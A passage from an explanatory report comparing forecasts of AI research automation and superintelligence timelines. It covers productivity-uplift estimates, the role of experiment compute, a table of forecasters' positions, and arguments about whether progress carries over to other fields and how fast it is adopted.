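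The same paper estimates that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised AI research productivity by at least 15 percent. Its rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, although the figure has been rising. If the index rises 15 points a year, productivity would grow about eightfold annually at the 15 percent rate and about 3.6-fold at the 9 percent rate. The estimate dates from September 2026, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and it relies on reported uplifts that may be wrong.

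More compute for experiments may also explain part of the faster progress at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause but did not rule out experiment compute. Tadepalli expects that Anthropic gave its researchers more chips, since a company should want to do this when its researchers become more productive. In one model, twice the usual experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast even if AI gave researchers no additional help.

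Tadepalli also doubts the very large estimates of researcher uplift. By the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of headcount, or 30 percent of compute, which implies an uplift of about 1.3. That figure probably understates AI's total contribution, because the alternative was the older GPT-5.2 rather than no AI. But it suggests that extra chips produced some of the speedup that Lifland and colleagues extrapolate, and a company can't double its chips as easily as it can copy an agent.

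### Comparing the forecasts

Forecasts can look further apart than they are because they refer to different milestones. Clark's milestone is an AI that builds its own successor, while OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel changed his position in November 2026, largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

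| Forecaster | Forecast or goal | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | At least a 60% chance of AI building its successor by the end of 2028 | Routine engineering drives progress, and current trends continue |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Agents can go from well-defined tasks to directing research |
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | The recent speedup carries through the remaining work |
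| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | Progress like that in mathematics extends to work that is harder to check |
| Tadepalli | No superintelligence in 2027 | Compute explains much of the speedup, or other fields lag behind AI research |

Mowshowitz's forecast is close to that of Lifland and colleagues, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated on Patel's podcast in November, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. But he also put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent, so a late median can still leave a substantial chance of a very early date.

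If forecasters agreed that research splits into benchmark-sized tasks, they would probably agree more closely about when agents could do the labor. The FutureSearch forecasters, for instance, would have little reason to allow 34 months for large codebases, missing tests, connected projects and specialized work. But forecasters could still disagree about how fast AI would then progress. Someone who thinks research needs labor and frontier experiments in fixed proportions could expect full automation of the labor in 2027 but only modest acceleration until companies build more data centers. Someone who thinks labor can substitute for compute could still expect progress to slow because ideas get harder to find.

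They could also disagree about whether progress in AI research carries over to other fields. Lifland and colleagues treat AI that outperforms experts in all fields as a further milestone of AI research. Tadepalli replies that reaching that milestone may depend on data from those fields, which better AI researchers can't produce by themselves, and that METR's assessment contains no evidence on this. Cotra calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result requires both that AI keeps speeding up AI research and that the gains extend to other fields.

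Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would probably still disagree with the faster forecasts even if AI automated all of AI research. In November 2026 they argued that how quickly AI's effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. A hospital, for example, might take years to adopt a system that a company's automated researchers built in a week. Their argument concerns what happens after the company has the system, so it is compatible with AI research being automated very soon.
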